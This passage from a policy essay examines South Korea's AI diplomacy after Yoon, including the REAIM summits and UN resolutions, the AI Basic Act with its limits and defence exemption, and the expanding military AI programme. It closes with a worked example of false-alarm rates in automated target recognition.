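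Kenya, one of the co-hosts in Seoul, has nonetheless announced a fourth REAIM summit, in Nairobi in April 2027, though some participants had expected A Coruña to be the last. The American declaration on military AI had competed with the Dutch and Korean series from the start, but the United States has suspended work on it, Just Security reports.

On the civilian side, other governments took up Seoul's idea of a network of AI safety institutes more readily than its idea of risk thresholds. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with Korea as a member. The ministers in Seoul had hoped to develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the French summit, but the statement that governments signed in Paris contains no thresholds.

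### After Yoon

Yoon declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024. The National Assembly voted to lift it within hours and impeached him on 14 December, which suspended his powers until the court removed him in April. Korea's AI diplomacy continued. The UN General Assembly adopted the first resolution on 24 December, and the Foreign Ministry opened its AI Diplomacy Division in February 2025, while an acting president ran the country.

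Lee Jae-myung, whom Yoon had beaten in 2022, won the election of June 2025. He dropped the phrase "global pivotal state" and spoke instead of pragmatic diplomacy, but he kept AI on the agenda. In September he chaired a UN Security Council debate on AI and international security. Korea's delegate later told the First Committee that around 80 states and observers had taken part, and called it the Council's first "high level open debate" on the subject. It was not the Council's first meeting on AI, which Britain had convened in 2023. Lee owed the chair partly to diplomacy under Yoon, when Korea won its two-year Council seat.

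Lee's government then brought back the resolution on military AI in 2025 and again in 2026. This could be a sign of lasting influence, because Lee, who is from the rival party, had good reason to abandon Yoon's projects and evidently thought this one worth keeping.

It could also be the routine work of a professional ministry. Korea has sponsored its resolution on young people and disarmament every two years since 2019, when Moon was president, and its delegate introduced the 2025 version in the same speech as the AI text. Korean diplomats already knew how to draft a modest resolution, gather co-sponsors and reintroduce it later, and on military AI they shared the work with the Dutch.

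The ministry probably explains most of the continuity, though Yoon's government deserves credit for choosing the subject and taking it to the UN. Once the resolution existed, keeping it going was easy. Korea came closest to diplomatic trouble over it in November 2025, when it pressed ahead despite American opposition, but Japan, Britain, Germany and nearly all of Washington's other allies voted the same way.

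## Whether Korea applied the rules at home

South Korea opened the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 without an AI law of its own. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada called this a "sobering reminder" of how hard it is to turn principles into action. About two weeks before the summit, the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, had warned that the chance would be lost if the National Assembly did not pass the AI bill that month. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary term ended.

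Korea's conduct at home matters because everything it promoted abroad in 2024 was voluntary. If a host binds itself to similar rules, other governments have some reason to think it means what it signed.

### The AI Basic Act

The AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act, began long before the summits. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, by the legal scholar Sangchul Park (2026), traces it to a December 2019 government strategy. Lawmakers introduced eleven versions, and a subcommittee approved a combined bill in February 2023. The bill stalled after civic groups and the National Human Rights Commission objected to a clause that would have allowed new AI products first and regulated them later.

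The next Assembly dropped the clause, merged 19 new bills into one and passed it on 26 December 2024, twelve days after impeaching Yoon. Choi describes "overwhelming bipartisan support" in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*. Lawmakers knew the text had gaps, and the chairman of the legislation committee told colleagues to pass it first and amend it later. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026, two days after the government promulgated the latest amendment.

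Most of the act's duties concern "high-impact" AI. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation published by the American research centre CSET, defines this as systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in one of ten named areas, including medical devices, hiring, loans and police use of face recognition. The government can add areas by decree. A business that supplies such a system must manage its risks, plan how to explain its results and keep a human supervising it. Businesses that offer generative AI must label what it produces. If the computing power used to train a model passes a set threshold, its developer must also assess and reduce the model's risks and report the results to the science minister.

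Two of these duties resemble promises that companies made in Seoul in May 2024, to watermark AI-generated content and to assess the risks of their most advanced models. Korea now has both in law, while Britain, its co-host, has preferred to adapt existing rules sector by sector. But the resemblance doesn't show that the summit shaped the Act. Sangchul Park attributes its design mainly to the European Union's AI Act, which the Science Ministry used as its model, and to the ministry's wish to extend its authority over a new industry. Park was involved in the policy debate, having advised against the European model in 2021 and later helped draft proposals to amend the Korean law.

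Korea's AI Framework Act is much milder than the EU's AI Act. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* (2025), it bans no uses of AI, whereas the EU bans eight practices. Its largest fine is 30 million won (about $21,000), while the EU's can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's global turnover. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reports that the Science Ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least a year, and to investigate only in exceptional cases such as deaths or human rights violations.

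A less obvious weakness of the Act is whom it protects. If a bank buys software that decides who gets a loan, the Act requires the supplier to protect and inform "users", and the Science Ministry's rules count the bank as a user. An applicant whom the software turns down is an "affected person". Sangchul Park finds only one provision that protects affected persons, the impact assessment, which the Act encourages but doesn't require. Park's criticism is persuasive here, since a bank can protect itself by contract and an applicant usually can't.

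Industrial policy takes up more of the Act than safety does. The chapter on developing AI and its industry has 17 articles, while the chapter on ethics and trust has ten (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). The revised decree that the government approved in July 2026 also promotes industry, with provisions on public procurement of AI products and support for start-ups, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026).

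Korea still did more than most of the countries that signed the Seoul texts, because even a lenient law that applies to every company in the country is a stronger commitment than a declaration. Sangchul Park calls the Act the first general AI law to be fully in force, since the EU is phasing in its own law and has proposed delaying part of it.

The AI Safety Institute is a more direct result of the May summit, where leaders backed a network of such bodies. The Science Ministry opened Korea's institute in November 2024, meeting its own deadline. A month later the Act gave the institute a legal basis and the task of researching policies, standards and methods to protect people from AI risks. The ministry that runs the institute is also responsible for promoting the AI industry, so the institute's independence depends a good deal on who the minister is.

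### The defence exemption

According to a paraphrase by NYCU, a university in Taiwan, Article 4 of the Act exempts AI systems "developed or used solely" for defence or security, provided that a presidential decree covers them.

The first condition is unclear because two sources word it differently. Chambers' *A New Era for AI*, an article on a legal publisher's website, has "developed *and* used exclusively" where NYCU has "or". If "and" is correct, a commercial model that the army later adopted would stay under the Act because its developer built it for other customers, but if "or" is correct, the army's copy could be exempt. The main texts of the two Seoul summits had not addressed this overlap between civilian and military AI either.

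Such exemptions are normal, and the EU's AI Act has a similar one, but Korean campaigners still objected. *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a report by two digital-rights groups, lists the exemption among the Korean Act's main controversies, along with the lack of banned uses and the weak penalties. Their complaint has some force because Korea had just asked 60 other states to endorse principles for military AI. Any Korean rules for the systems that REAIM addressed have to come from the Defence Ministry or from international law.

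### The military programme

Yoon's government announced its basic plan for military AI, Defense Innovation 4.0, in March 2023, a few weeks after the first REAIM summit. *국방 AI 핵심기술개발 현황 분석과 발전 방안 고찰* (Kim Soo-gwan, 2023), a Korean study of core defence AI technology, describes how the government sorted defence research into ten fields and 30 sub-fields. The government was also setting up a defence AI centre, which opened in 2024, to prepare the legal and institutional groundwork.

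The government planned to move towards autonomy gradually. The Yoon Suk Yeol Administration's *National Security Strategy* tied the stepwise expansion of South Korea's mixed units of soldiers and AI-based machines to "the pace of technological development". The plan for these units did not settle how much the machines could decide on their own.

North Korea was the most pressing motive. South Korea's defence includes Kill Chain, a plan to destroy North Korean missiles before launch if there are clear signs that the North is about to use them. A mobile launcher may be in the open only briefly, so software that finds it sooner is valuable, and every extra human check delays a strike.

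The army is also running short of soldiers. The strategy treats a smaller force as inevitable because of the "steep population decline", and using machines to do conscripts' work is an obvious response.

Exports were the third motive. Korean arms sales reached $17.3 billion in 2022, up from $7.25 billion in 2021 and about $3 billion annually before that. The government wanted a "virtuous cycle" in which foreign sales would pay for a stronger industry, which would build better weapons for Korea's own forces and for more customers.

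Lee Jae-myung's government has expanded the programme. The national AI action plan, the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), lists AI-based defence as one of 12 strategic fields. The Defence Ministry created an assistant minister's post for AI and advanced technology, and its draft decree, *방위사업법 시행령 일부개정령안*, would give the holder a seat on the committee that oversees arms procurement.

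On 12 October 2026 the ministry opened the first of five defence AI hubs, at Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. Jhoo (2026), in *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems*, reports that each hub will have its own speciality:

| Hub | Work |
|---|---|
| Pangyo | Robots for clearing mines, disposing of explosives and detecting hazardous chemicals |
| Yongsan | Command and control, using classified military data |
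| Daejeon | Agentic AI, which carries out tasks of several steps by itself |
| Busan | Maritime logistics |
| Yangjae | Automated target recognition for the air force |

The hubs have a different purpose from the 2024 centre and different participants. Kim Soo-gwan describes the centre as a way to build the institutions for defence AI. The hubs are meant to turn civilian software and robotics into front-line equipment, and they involve universities from the start. Ajou University helps run Pangyo, and the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology will support Daejeon. The ministry has begun with its least controversial work, since few people would object to a robot that clears mines. The work at Yongsan and Yangjae is closer to decisions about whom to attack.

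Some of the AI already in service is more mundane. *Can't answer it all, but South Korean Army AI cuts paperwork* (Hwang, 2026) reports that the army developed its own generative system, Arvis, and began using it in 2026. At a demonstration for reporters in October, someone asked Arvis where Kim Jong-un was, and it replied that it did not have access to that information.

Korea's commercial AI companies have also moved into defence. *AI model rivalry expands into defense sector* (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026) reports that Naver's cloud business set up its first team solely for military work in June 2026. The company wants to combine battlefield data with its HyperCLOVA X model to produce "intelligence that commanders can act on". It plans to build small data centres for bases and ships that would keep working if the network failed, and to station engineers with military customers, as the American company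 Palantir does. Another developer, NC AI, won a place with Hyundai Rotem on a state project to build a simulator and modular robots for future battlefields.

Naver had signed both sets of company promises at the May 2024 summit. Its move into defence doesn't break either, but it shows how quickly a company from the civilian summit could become a supplier for the uses discussed at the military one.

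### Selling the technology and writing the rules

A country that makes and exports military AI has good reason to prefer flexible, non-binding rules, because a firm limit could rule out a product or a customer. The Blueprint's assurance that responsible AI does not hamper development places no such limit on exporters.

Korea did little to separate the two roles at REAIM. Korean companies exhibited in the lobby of the summit venue, the Lotte Hotel, on both days. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote afterwards that the firms had learned more about responsible AI and had used the chance "to promote their products and technologies to visitors from around the world". A photograph in the Ministry of National Defense's *The military application of AI is a double-edged sword... requiring global cooperation* (2024) shows the foreign and defence ministers at the booths of the state's Agency for Defense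 Development, watching a robot explore by itself. The defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, warned delegates in his welcome speech that misuse of military AI could have "severe consequences", and that afternoon he discussed cooperation between defence industries with his Dutch counterpart.

This means Korea can't present itself as a neutral broker between states that build such weapons and states that fear them. None of it was secret or improper, and it doesn't prove that commercial interests shaped the text.

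The usual reply is that states that build the weapons would not follow rules they had no part in writing. South Korea itself, for example, has never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, and it considers the mines necessary on its border with the North. On this view, a loose text with 61 endorsements, some from major arms producers, is worth more than a strict one that those producers ignore.

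That is a good argument for including Korea in the talks, but a weaker one for leaving the rules loose. Even if a government thought other states would accept nothing stricter than the Blueprint, it could still hold its own forces to a stricter standard. The charge of self-interest would then be much weaker.

Korea already has one binding duty of this kind. As a party to the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, it must determine whether any new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. This duty covers weapons that use AI and does not depend on REAIM. But the protocol does not require states to publish their reviews, and reviewing a weapon does not set rules for the people who use it.

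Cho told the Seoul summit that states now had to turn the Blueprint's principles into "concrete actions". The defence AI centre was an obvious place to do this because it was meant to prepare the legal groundwork. News reports about the hubs focus on equipment, but this is weak evidence about the ministry's internal rules, because reporters at an opening ceremony seldom ask about legal procedure. Detailed public rules for Korean commanders would be far better evidence of leadership than another summit.

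Korea has accepted the idea of limits on autonomous weapons but has kept them close to existing law. In December 2023 it voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on such weapons, which asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views and banned nothing. That year it also joined the United States, Britain, Japan, Australia, Canada and Poland in proposing draft articles at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. The articles included prohibitions, but the sponsors based them on existing humanitarian law. One would expect this position from a cautious exporter, but also from an American ally facing North Korea, so it doesn't show which motive mattered more.

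### A worked example: target recognition

The air force's planned work at Yangjae shows what following the Blueprint would involve. Automated target recognition software searches images from cameras, radar or other sensors for objects of military interest. Such a system might, for example, look for mobile missile launchers in North Korea and mark each likely one for an officer. A person would still have to order the attack, so the system would not be an autonomous weapon. It would become part of one if its identification of a target could trigger an attack without further human action.

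Paragraph 9 of the Blueprint matters when the system makes mistakes. Suppose the sensors cover 10,000 vehicles, ten of which are launchers. If the software detects 95 per cent of launchers and wrongly marks 1 per cent of other vehicles, it would correctly mark nine or ten launchers and wrongly mark about 100 other vehicles. Fewer than one alert in ten would be real, even though the software would be right about 99 per cent of the vehicles.

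The principle of reliability would therefore require the air force to test the system on realistic numbers of lorries, buses and decoys, in good and bad weather, and again whenever engineers retrained the software. To comply with international law, it would need lawyers to judge whether crews could still tell civilian vehicles from military ones when using the system. Explainability would mean showing the officer what the software had reacted to, such as the shape of a launch tube, and its confidence level.

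The principle of human responsibility is simple to write down because the air force can name the officer who answers for a strike. "Appropriate human involvement" is much harder to define because it depends on the officer's time and information. An officer with five minutes and a second source of images can reject false alerts, but one with ten seconds and a hundred alerts would mostly approve what the software had chosen. Kill Chain creates pressure for such fast decisions, and the Blueprint's wording would allow either arrangement.

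Very little of this is public. Jhoo identifies the task, the armed service and the location in the plans, but not the aircraft, the error rates or the officer's role in the decision. The ministry has good reason to keep some of these details secret, since North Korea could use the error rates to design better decoys. But it could still publish who must approve a strike, what that officer must check first, and whether lawyers have reviewed the system, because this information would not help North Korea hide its launchers.
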